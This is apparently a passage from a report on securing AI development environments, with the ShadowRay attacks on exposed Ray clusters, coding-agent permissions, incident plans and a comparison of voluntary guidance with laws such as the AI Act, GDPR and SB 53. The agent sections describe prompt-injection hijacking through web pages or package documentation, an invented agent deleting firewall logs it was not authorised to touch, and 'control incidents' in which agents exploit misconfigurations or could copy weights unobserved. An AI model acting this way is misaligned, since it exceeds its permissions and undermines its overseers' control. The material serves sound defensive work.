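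| Data store | Keeping datasets and models | People forget copies they made for a test |
| Experiment tracker | Recording the settings and results of training runs | It is often an outside service, and may receive samples of the data |
| Rented accelerators | Training on a cloud company's AI chips | The control page may be open to the internet |
| Coding agent | Writing, running and changing code | It often has all of its user's access |

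These parts are usually less well protected than production, the live system that customers use. Engineers change production rarely and test each change first. Booth and colleagues call model development "still much more of an art than an exact science", and developers go back and forth between code, data and settings many times. If a security check takes ten minutes, an engineer who makes 20 attempts a day would spend more than three hours on checks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), which republished the 2023 Guidelines, acknowledges that security "can often be a secondary consideration" when development moves fast. People also tend to consider a test system unimportant because no customer uses it, even when it holds the same data as the live one.

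### Attacks through exposed Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI training and other heavy computing across a cluster of machines. Anyone who could open a cluster's control page could make it run any program, because Ray did not verify users' identities. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, considers this a feature. It says Ray is meant for closed networks and that users have to keep outsiders away. But some set-up guides and templates, including official ones, left the control page open to every network.

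In March 2024 the security firm Oligo Security reported that attackers had been exploiting this for about seven months. It found hundreds of compromised clusters containing thousands of servers, and many of the clusters ran with full administrator rights. The attackers mostly used the chips to mine cryptocurrency, but the machines also held database passwords, payment and Slack tokens, and Hugging Face tokens that would let an attacker replace a company's published models.

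MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected by the campaign. OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classifies the campaign as an incident that caused real harm, even though Anyscale disputes that Ray has a flaw. The dispute made things worse because many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws and therefore did not warn users.

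A different group of attackers later exploited the same weakness, possibly from September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the paper does not give the number of victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, but the cause is not in doubt and a developer can check for it without buying anything. Upgrading Ray does not fix the weakness, so someone has to try to open the control page from outside the company's network and block outside access if it loads.

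The Ray attacks also show how keys leak. Oligo found some keys in the settings of running programs and warned that others could be in the saved history of typed commands. Notebooks and repositories can expose keys too. If an engineer prints a program's settings, including a key, in a notebook and uploads the file, everyone with access to the repository can read the key. Deleting it from the next version doesn't remove it from the repository's history, so the engineer should cancel the key immediately, before cleaning up the file. A tool that clears a notebook's results before each upload prevents many such leaks and takes no extra time.

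### The steps and what they cost

| Step | EN 304 223 | SP 800-218A |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Shall (5.2.2-3) | PO.5.1, high priority |
| Least privilege | Shall (5.2.2-1, 5.2.2-3) | PO.5.1, PS.1.1 to PS.1.3, high priority |
| Private training data kept inside | Shall (5.2.2-3) | PO.5.1, PS.1.2, high priority |
| Short-lived credentials | Not specified | PO.5.1 covers only the search for readable keys |
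| Restricted network access | Not specified | Isolation in PO.5.1, offline environments for weights in PS.1.3 |
| Monitored builds and training | Should, for infrastructure in general (5.1.3-4) | PO.5.1, PO.5.3, high priority |
| Cloud contracts | Should (5.2.2-6) | PO.1.3, for software suppliers, medium priority |
| Incident and recovery plans | Shall (5.2.2-5) | No task for training environments |

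Three of these tasks, PO.5.3, PS.1.2 and PS.1.3, are not in NIST's general software framework. NIST added them to cover monitoring of development environments, training data and weights. Neither ETSI nor NIST estimates how much the steps slow researchers down. Booth and colleagues say only that organisations should consider cost and feasibility, and ideally automate most of the work.

**Separation** limits what an intruder can reach from one compromised machine. Technical controls have to keep ETSI's dedicated environments apart, so a written rule against copying data is not enough. The environments need different logins and a network that blocks traffic between them. Booth and colleagues also recommend storing weights apart from training data, and keeping reward models, which score a model's answers during training, apart from both. The main drawback is that engineers can't try code on real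 data from their laptops. They can write it using invented messages in the same format, then send the code to the training machine, which returns error reports that contain no customer text.

**Private training data** shall be present only in the training and development environments. This is hard to apply at the 40-person company because its support-desk program has to hold customers' messages for staff to answer. A sensible reading is that the rule covers the fine-tuning dataset but not the original messages. The drafting tool still couldn't look up similar cases in that dataset while writing a reply. ETSI doesn't mention backups, so the company should treat an offline copy of the dataset as part of the training environment and give it the same protection.

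**Least privilege** has only weak support in provision 5.2.2-1, which tells developers to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" but not to adopt any. Provision 5.2.2-3 supports it more firmly. Booth and colleagues add that if an adapted model learned from sensitive data, the developer should consider restricting the model to people already allowed to see that data. Researchers lose time when they wait for access. Ready-made roles can reduce these delays, as can temporary access that a colleague can approve within minutes and that ends automatically.

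**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a stolen key is useful. A permanent key left on a Ray cluster could have worked for all seven months of the first campaign, whereas one issued for a working day would have expired that evening. An eight-hour key is long enough for the company's fine-tuning, which takes about two hours, so it addresses researchers' worry that a key will expire mid-run. For runs that last weeks, the training machine can request new keys itself. The risk then moves to whatever proves the machine's identity, so that needs strong protection.

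**Restricted network access** works best as an allowlist, which blocks every address except those on a short list. A training machine may need to reach only the internal model store, the package store and the log server. Researchers who need a new library must wait for someone to check it, which is irritating. An internal package store that already holds the few hundred packages people commonly use removes most of the delay, and researchers can still read documentation on their laptops.

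**Monitored builds** matter because a build pipeline can change what every customer receives, as in the LiteLLM attack. Each build should run on a fresh machine that the pipeline deletes afterwards, and a second person should approve changes to the build instructions. Booth and colleagues also recommend continuously monitoring training activity and changes in the model registry. Alerts should cover events with no innocent explanation, such as a new model in the registry without a matching training run, because alerts on every unusual event would produce so many false alarms that people would stop reading them. To keep builds fast, the team can run quick checks on every change and slow ones overnight.

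**Cloud contracts** need the same terms as other supplier contracts, plus access to the provider's logs and deletion of the developer's data after each job. ETSI has a separate specification for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the specification prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine, and covers auditing and incident response. A customer could ask whether its provider follows it.

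A contract does not protect a customer that configures its own rented machines badly, as many Ray users did. A spending alert can help the customer notice the resulting misuse. Lumelsky and Elbaz price an A100, a common AI chip, at $3 to $4 an hour, so a hidden cryptocurrency miner running non-stop on one chip would cost the customer $2,160 to $2,880 a month. An alert set at $50 would allow at least 12 hours of training on one chip and would go off within about a day of such a miner starting.

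### Coding agents as users

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and installs packages for an engineer. It often works under the engineer's own login, so it can open whatever the engineer can, and the logs don't show which of them did what. An attacker can also hijack the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or a package's documentation.

The main guidance on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US co-wrote in May. In one of its invented scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and checks the agent's permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent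 took every action. In another scenario, an agent is installing updates when an employee asks it to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The employee has no authority over the logs, but the agent deletes them because its own permissions allow it.

The agencies make more than 100 recommendations without ranking them. These matter most for a coding agent:

- It has its own identity and keys, so that logs show its actions separately.
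- It gets only the access its task needs, with credentials that expire when the job ends.
- The system checks its permission at every request, not just at the start.
- It cannot change its own privileges or write to the logs.
- A person approves system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of important records.
- The system's designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need approval.
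- Staff can return the system to an earlier state.

The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps that limit. The limit fits coding agents badly, because none of the guidance's scenarios features a coding agent and code that will run in a live product is hardly low-risk. Few developers are likely to stop using coding agents because of this advice. A workable compromise is to have the agent write code where mistakes do little harm, have a person review it, and then run it somewhere the agent cannot enter.

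For the 40-person company, the permissions might look like this:

| Allow | Require a person's approval | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit a separate copy of the code | Merge the changes into the main version | Approve its own changes |
| Run tests on invented messages | Connect to an address outside the allowlist | Open the support archive or dataset |
| Install packages from the internal store | Add a package to that store | Hold publishing, payment or production keys |
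| Read error reports without customers' text | Delete a branch or a test result | Change permissions, logs or build instructions |

The middle column should stay short, because an engineer who gets 80 approval requests a day will start to accept them without reading, and approval will no longer protect anything. It is usually better to withhold a permission, or to make the action easy to undo and allow it.

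### Incidents during training and testing

Agents can also exceed their instructions when no attacker is involved. After several such incidents in 2026, NIST, CISA and NSA issued ten voluntary practices that October for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson (2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed cyber security guidance on sandboxes for testing models in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

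NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Hijacking by an outsider does not count, because the outsider instructed the agent. The practices also cover near misses.

Many of the technical controls are familiar, including least privilege, a network allowlist and a monitored gateway for any connection the agent needs. Others are more specific to agents. Developers should use infrastructure only once where possible, restrict communication between agents, and look for any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. They should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations "frequently". This gives developers more reason to harden a test environment, because a capable agent working inside it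 may find a forgotten open port on the first day, while outsiders might not notice it for months.

The two leading American developers have gone further than an allowlist. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Removing access makes some tests less realistic, since they can't show how an agent would behave on the live web. Copies of websites on a closed network can restore part of that realism.

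### Incident and recovery plans

ETSI requires an incident management plan and a recovery plan but does not specify what either should contain. Ordinary plans are a good start but leave gaps. Robert Saul, who leads the customer incident team at Amazon Web Services, argued in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for a workshop in May that every phase of the standard response needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an agent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of its general incident guidelines as future work, so for now developers have to fill the gaps themselves.

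In slides for the workshop, Saul (2026) recommended that the developer list every key and account that belongs to a program, map where data flows, describe how the system fails, and draw a decision tree for containment. The tree should show what staff can disconnect without stopping the business, and the consequences of doing nothing.

Suppose the 40-person company's training server starts sending data to an unknown address on a Saturday night. The plan might run as follows:

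1. Whoever sees the alert disconnects the server from the network, without asking permission, and leaves it switched on so that evidence in its memory survives.
2. The lead engineer cancels every key on the list for that server.
3. An engineer compares the models in the internal store with hashes kept on another machine.
4. If any hash differs, staff switch off the drafting tool and write replies by hand.
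5. The head of support works out which customers' messages were on the server and whom the company has to tell.
6. Engineers rebuild the server, restore the last clean release and close the way in before they reconnect anything.

The first step is easy to authorise in advance because no customer depends on the training server. The third addresses a question from SANS, a cyber security training organisation, about whether the company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. If the hashes are on the compromised server, the company can't prove that the files are intact. SANS also suggests checking whether the company could manage if its AI provider's model refused to examine the attacker's files during an incident. An open-weight model on a separate machine would be a reasonable fallback.

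A drill can take an hour. One person announces that the training server is compromised, and a colleague times how long it takes to disconnect the server and cancel its keys. The first drill will probably reveal a key that nobody had recorded.

Outsiders may notice a problem first, as when a tip alerted Anthropic to its contractors' access. ETSI requires developers and system operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. For a small company, this can be a web page with an email address that someone checks every day and a promise not to sue people who report faults in good faith.

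### The 40-person company's zones

| Zone | Who may enter | What may enter | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | Engineers, the coding agent under its own login | Code, invented messages | Archive, dataset, adapted model |
| Code repository and build server | Engineers, the agent with proposals only | Reviewed code, checked packages | Keys in readable form, customers' text |
| Quarantine machine | Lead engineer | New models and packages from outside | All company data and passwords |
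| Training server | Lead engineer, head of support | Dataset, base model, approved scripts | Internet, coding agents |
| Internal store | The same two people can write, servers can only read | Models and packages that passed the checks | Anything straight from the internet |
| Drafting server | Support staff, through the drafting program only | New emails, the current release | Dataset, training scripts |
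| Log server | Office manager | Records from the other zones, which can add but not delete | Agents, engineers' ordinary logins |

The contractor who maintains the servers gets a named login that works only during agreed visits. If the company rents chips for a larger run, the rented machine counts as part of the training zone, and the lead engineer deletes it when the run ends.

The company can run several of the seven zones on the same hardware as virtual machines with separate files and logins. If it has only one graphics card, it can stop the drafting program at night, fine-tune for two hours and restart the program before staff arrive. However, anyone who administers the shared hardware can reach every zone on it, so the log server and the quarantine machine should be separate computers. Old laptops would be adequate for both.

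## How the guidance differs from binding law

ETSI's provisions are voluntary, so no authority can fine the 40-person company for putting its log server in the wrong zone. But a data protection regulator can fine it for storing customers' messages insecurely, and may consult similar guidance when deciding what a careful company would have done. The UK government tells readers of its Code that anyone who uses personal data in an AI system may also have duties under data protection law.

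### Six points of difference

| | Voluntary guidance | Binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The developer's own decision, or a customer's demand | A legislature, whether or not the developer agrees |
| Whom it covers | Almost anyone who builds or runs an AI system | Whoever fits a legal definition |
| What triggers it | Starting an AI project | Selling in a market, handling personal data, passing a computing threshold |
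| How exact it is | Names many measures, seldom says how much is enough | Exact about dates, reports and fines, vague about security itself |
| Proof | None, unless a customer asks | Documents, assessments and reports that an authority can demand |
| After a breach | Perhaps a lost customer | Fines, orders to fix or withdraw a product, sometimes compensation |

Guidance on AI security is mostly more precise than the law. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the model components they pass on, whereas the EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" cybersecurity and leaves the choice of measures to the developer and to technical standards. The law is stricter mainly in requiring proof. A developer that handles personal data in the EU must be able to demonstrate that it complies, while one that follows the UK Code need not show anyone its work.

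### The duties that bind AI developers

| Law | Who has the duty | Security duty | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate cybersecurity throughout the life cycle | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
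| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Secure design, component list, handling of flaws | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | €15 million or 2.5% |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Anyone who handles personal data | Security appropriate to the risk | 25 May 2018 | €10 million or 2% |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
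| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the EU laws, the cap is normally the higher figure, but the AI Act uses the lower figure for small and medium-sized firms. For such a firm with a turnover of €5 million, the cap would be €150,000.

**Article 15** covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment or credit scoring and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. This list closely matches the guidance but sets no measure of success. Article 15 requires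 the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but mentions none for cybersecurity. The words "third parties" also leave unclear how far a provider must guard against its own employees.

The terms can mislead engineers too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in output, whether or not an attacker caused them. Article 15 puts faults and errors under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, so a good robustness score may cover only one of these two requirements.

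These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer's recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays the same might therefore never have to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

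Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the July 2026 amendments did not change the Act's duties on general-purpose models, including those in Article 55. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, but Article 113 excluded the fines from that start date, so the Commission has been able to impose them only since 2 August 2026.

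**The Cyber Resilience Act** applies to software and hardware that connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. From December 2027, they must also design products securely, check the components they take from others and keep a software bill of materials. Services that run only on the provider's servers are mostly outside the Act, as is software that a company writes only for its own use.

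**Article 32 of the GDPR**, the EU's data protection law, applies to far more AI developers than the others because so much training data is personal. It requires security that suits the risk, given the state of the art and the cost. Its examples are encryption, replacing names with codes, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing. The UK kept this duty after leaving the EU, with a maximum fine of £8.7 million or 2% of turnover.

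SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish a framework covering ten matters, including how it secures unreleased weights against theft and tampering by outsiders or insiders. The act sets no minimum level of security. A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, but it may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may also leave details out of the published framework if disclosing them would endanger its security.

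Under California's reporting rule, theft of model weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a foreign government has copied its best model may therefore have nothing to report to the state under that heading.

New York copied this definition. Its law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), differs from California's mainly in procedure. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office, renew it every two years and help pay the office's costs. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

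Congress could override both state laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order cannot repeal those laws itself. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A developer should not drop its California framework because of either draft.

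The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The UK Parliament's page says the pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals with systems that support essential activities. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* lists data centres, managed service providers and designated critical suppliers among the businesses the Bill would newly cover. An AI developer would come under the Bill if it were one of these businesses, but training a model would not in itself bring it under the Bill. The Bill was due to enter committee stage in the House of Lords on 1 September 2026, and ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expected it to become law late that year but to have little practical effect until about 2028.

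### The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models

Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties it helps developers meet are legally binding. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

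That chapter gives specifics for the "adequate level of cybersecurity" that Article 55 requires. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They keep a register of every stored copy of the weights, encrypt those copies and restrict who can reach them. The commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic's standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so the Commission may have to decide whether a goal with that exception covers insiders well enough.

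A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, non-signatories have to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. A developer that refuses to sign therefore avoids the Code's particular measures but still has to prove that its own are good enough. Signing is not a complete defence, since only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The maximum fine for breaches is the same for signatories and non-signatories, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*.

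### Suppliers, inventories and weights side by side

| Task | What the guidance asks | What the law demands |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting suppliers | Risk assessment and due diligence for every outside component and provider | A written agreement for high-risk AI; due diligence on components of digital products; a contract with anyone who handles personal data for the company |
| Inventory | A comprehensive list of assets and how they depend on each other | A list of at least a product's top-level components; records of how the company uses personal data; technical documents for high-risk AI |
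| Protecting weights | Proportionate protection for weights that could be confidential | Adequate protection for models with systemic risk; a published framework in California; security under the GDPR if weights contain personal data |

Unlike the guidance, the law helps small buyers by placing a duty on their suppliers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. Both sides can face fines, because lawmakers added this duty to the list in *Article 99* in July 2026. A supplier of free, open-source tools is exempt, but a supplier of a general-purpose model is not, even if it gives the model away. The maker of a model with a million downloads probably could not sign a separate agreement with each user, so standard terms seem the only practical answer.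 The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary ones.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles in the Act. If a model passes through a fine-tuner, a host and a software vendor before it reaches the high-risk provider, that provider may have a contract only with the vendor. The duty helps most with direct suppliers, which the provider can question most easily even without it.

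The guidance asks for broader inventories than the law does. The Cyber Resilience Act's component list need cover only a product's top-level software dependencies. Leaving the support archive on a rented test server may breach Article 32 of the GDPR, but none of these laws explicitly calls for a list of every copy, as ETSI's provision does.

Legal requirements to protect model weights mostly apply to a handful of companies, but the GDPR is the exception. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If the 40-person company's adapted model can repeat customers' addresses, the GDPR requires the company to protect the model's weights as well as the archive.

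### How voluntary text gains force

The simplest way to make guidance binding is to write it into a contract. If a customer's terms require the developer to follow EN 304 223, ignoring it is a breach, and the customer can claim damages or leave. A public buyer can use procurement rules to make guidance compulsory for a whole industry within months, but a new memorandum can undo those rules just as fast. From 2022 the White House budget office told US agencies to obtain promises from software producers that they followed practices drawn from NIST's SSDF. In January 2026 it withdrew the instruction and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

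In the EU, a harmonised standard has a stronger effect. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard for a particular law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, so an authority that disagrees has to show why. The company may choose another method, but it then has to explain how that method meets the duty.

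The Commission appears not to have cited EN 304 223 and is unlikely to, given the standard's origin. It grew out of the UK Code, whereas the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act. Their draft on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is a separate document. Following EN 304 223 may help a developer do much of the work that Article 15 requires, but it creates no presumption of conformity.

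Regulators and courts can also use guidance to decide what reasonable care means. In 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Tuckers Solicitors, a London law firm, £98,000 after a ransomware attack. The NCSC recommended requiring a second authentication factor for remote access, and the firm had not done so. The advice was not law, but it helped show that the precaution was well known and affordable.

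Following common practice is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer whose rivals all skip hash checks could face the same argument, and published guidance recommending the checks would make it easier for a claimant to win. Some legislatures reward companies that follow guidance. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company whose security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or ISO's, has a defence against certain claims after a data breach.

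A developer can also become liable by overstating its compliance. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle US government allegations that it had sold insecure systems to agencies and falsely stated that its software met ISO and NIST standards. Illumina did not admit liability. Consumer law in the UK and EU bans traders from claiming to have signed a code of conduct when they have not. California and New York forbid large frontier developers from making materially false statements about following their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

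Two newer routes to making guidance or commitments binding depend on the developer's consent. California's emergency office may designate federal guidance on incident reporting as a substitute for the state's own rule. A developer that opts in and then fails to follow that guidance breaks state law. Under the EU's July 2026 amendments, a company under investigation by the AI Office may offer commitments, which the office can make binding. Breaking them can then lead to a fine. Guidance can also influence developers less formally. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them. Few developers can therefore safely ignore them.

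### The precedent of connected devices

The UK has already turned one voluntary security code into law. In October 2018 the government published a code for makers of connected consumer products, such as cameras, toys and smart speakers. Attackers had been taking over huge numbers of these devices, often by trying the password that came with every unit. The first three of the code's 13 guidelines were to stop using default passwords, give people a way to report security faults, and keep software updated.

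ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The UK government consulted on binding rules in May 2019, before the standard came out and only seven months after publishing the code. Uptake remained low. In 2021 a survey for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, found that only about one manufacturer in five had a public policy for reporting faults, although such a policy costs little.

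Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover only the top three guidelines, and their version of the third is weaker because a manufacturer must state how long it will provide security updates, but the rules set no minimum period. A manufacturer can meet the requirements by following the matching provisions of EN 303 645. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

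The EU instead added security requirements to its existing radio equipment rules. These requirements took effect in August 2025, but the EU did not adopt EN 303 645 as the harmonised standard for them. CEN and CENELEC wrote a new series, EN 18031. The Commission cited it with restrictions, and withheld the presumption of compliance from devices that let users skip setting a password. Even a widely used ETSI standard may therefore not become the EU's official route to compliance.

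The AI Code became a European Standard in 11 months, compared with 20 months for the devices code. The devices code took five and a half years to become enforceable law. On the same timescale, the AI Code would become enforceable law in the middle of 2030, but that date is only an illustration, since the government has not announced a plan to legislate.

The precedent also suggests that the provisions that are easiest to enforce would become law first. An inspector can check whether two cameras have the same password, and published hashes and a vulnerability disclosure policy are about as easy to check. "Proportionate protections" for weights are harder to check, although failing to protect the weights could cause far greater harm. A law built in the same way might therefore leave out the most important provisions.

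### The argument over compulsion

Supporters of voluntary guidance argue that it is faster than law. NCSC and CISA published their guidelines a year after ChatGPT's release. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's security duties for high-risk systems will start to apply more than six and a half years later. But developers can be slow to adopt published guidance, as the device makers were.

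Flexibility is a better argument for voluntary guidance. Advice on agents that made sense in 2024 could be useless now, and agencies can rewrite guidance without a vote. Legislators know this, so they write "appropriate" and "adequate" into laws and leave the details to standards. The law then depends on those standards, and when they were late, the EU had to postpone the duties that relied on them.

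Countries can also agree on guidance more easily than on law. Agencies from 18 countries signed the 2023 Guidelines, and it is hard to imagine all of them agreeing on a statute. Agreement may be easier because guidance commits nobody to anything, but the devices code suggests that guidance can still influence law, since a shared standard gave several countries a common starting point for their own rules.

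The case for binding law starts with companies' incentives. Suppose a measure costs a company £20,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a leak from 5% to 1%. A leak would cost the company £200,000 and its customers £600,000. The measure would save the company an average of £8,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. Counting the customers' losses as well, the average saving is £32,000 a year, and the measure is worth buying. Voluntary guidance doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves the decision to the company, and the customers who would benefit most have no say.

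Fines and compensation can partly make up for the lack of binding security rules without prescribing specific measures. This approach works fairly well for personal data, where the GDPR already applies, but badly for the theft of a frontier model. Victims of an attack with a stolen model may never learn where the model came from, and the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

Anthropic says it cannot promise security against nation-states while its rivals do not. A legal duty on every leading developer would solve this problem at least among domestic rivals, although it would not bind developers in other countries. California's legislature gave a related reason for binding rules in SB 53. It said that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

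Some critics think such laws still require too little. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting, drawing on the best industry commitments, and hold companies to the resulting standards. It praised the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The final version replaced that text with one much closer to California's law.

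Opponents of binding rules reply that a poor rule is hard to remove and that paperwork burdens small firms most. These are good reasons not to impose a detailed statute on a company that drafts customer emails, but they are much weaker objections to a rule for a few developers with revenue above $500 million. The case for binding rules is therefore strongest for the weights of the most capable models. So far, European law requires "adequate" protection for these weights, and California law requires developers to be honest about their own plans.

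### The 40-person company in three markets

Suppose the company sells goods online to customers in the UK, the EU and California, and uses its drafting tool to answer them all.

| Market | What binds the company | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Article 32 of the UK GDPR | The UK Code; the pending Bill, unless the company fits one of its categories |
| EU | Article 32 of the GDPR, even without an office there | Articles 15 and 55 of the AI Act; the Cyber Resilience Act, while the tool stays in-house |
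| California | State law on reasonable security for certain personal data | SB 53 |

Drafting replies about parcels is not a high-risk use, and the model is well below the thresholds for the most capable models. If its maker trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 7 × 10^23 calculations, roughly a fourteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's fine-tuning used about 1/80,000 of that amount.

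California's general law on personal data has no minimum company size, but it covers only certain combinations of data, such as a name with medical details or a passport number. Customers sometimes include these details in emails. Deleting those details from the archive would reduce the company's legal exposure in California and the harm from a leak, in California or elsewhere.

In all three markets, the law requires the company to protect personal data with reasonable care. Its inventory, supplier contracts, test results and record of who can open the archive would help it answer a regulator. The company should keep dated copies, because a regulator will ask what it was doing before the leak.

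The company's position changes if it starts selling the drafting tool to other shops. A downloadable version would bring it under the Cyber Resilience Act, so it would need a component list and someone to send a warning within 24 hours, even at a weekend. If a customer adapted the tool to rank job applicants, Article 25 of the AI Act would make that customer the provider of a high-risk system, and the company would have to supply documents, details of known failure modes and access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its tool into a high-risk system, and it should include that statement in the terms of sale from the first day.

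Buyers may ask whether the tool complies with EN 304 223. The company should answer yes only if it can produce evidence that it meets every applicable "shall" provision. If it has only used the standard as a checklist, it should say so.

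## Judging whether the work has been done, and whether it helps

EN 304 223 has 72 provisions, 49 of which contain a "shall". When a developer claims to follow the standard, outsiders can check very few of these provisions without its help. They can see whether the developer has published a vulnerability disclosure policy, but not whether its private training data stays inside the training environment. For most provisions, an assessor has to visit the developer, ask questions and run tests. The assessor may be a paid auditor, a customer's engineer or a colleague from another team. ETSI recommends using independent security testers with skills relevant to the AI system, but does not require it.

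### How a provision becomes a test

The assessor first rewrites the provision as a testable claim about one system. For the 40-person company, the duty to keep a comprehensive inventory might become "this spreadsheet lists every machine that holds a copy of the support archive". The assessor then works out what evidence should exist if the claim is true, collects it and reaches a verdict.

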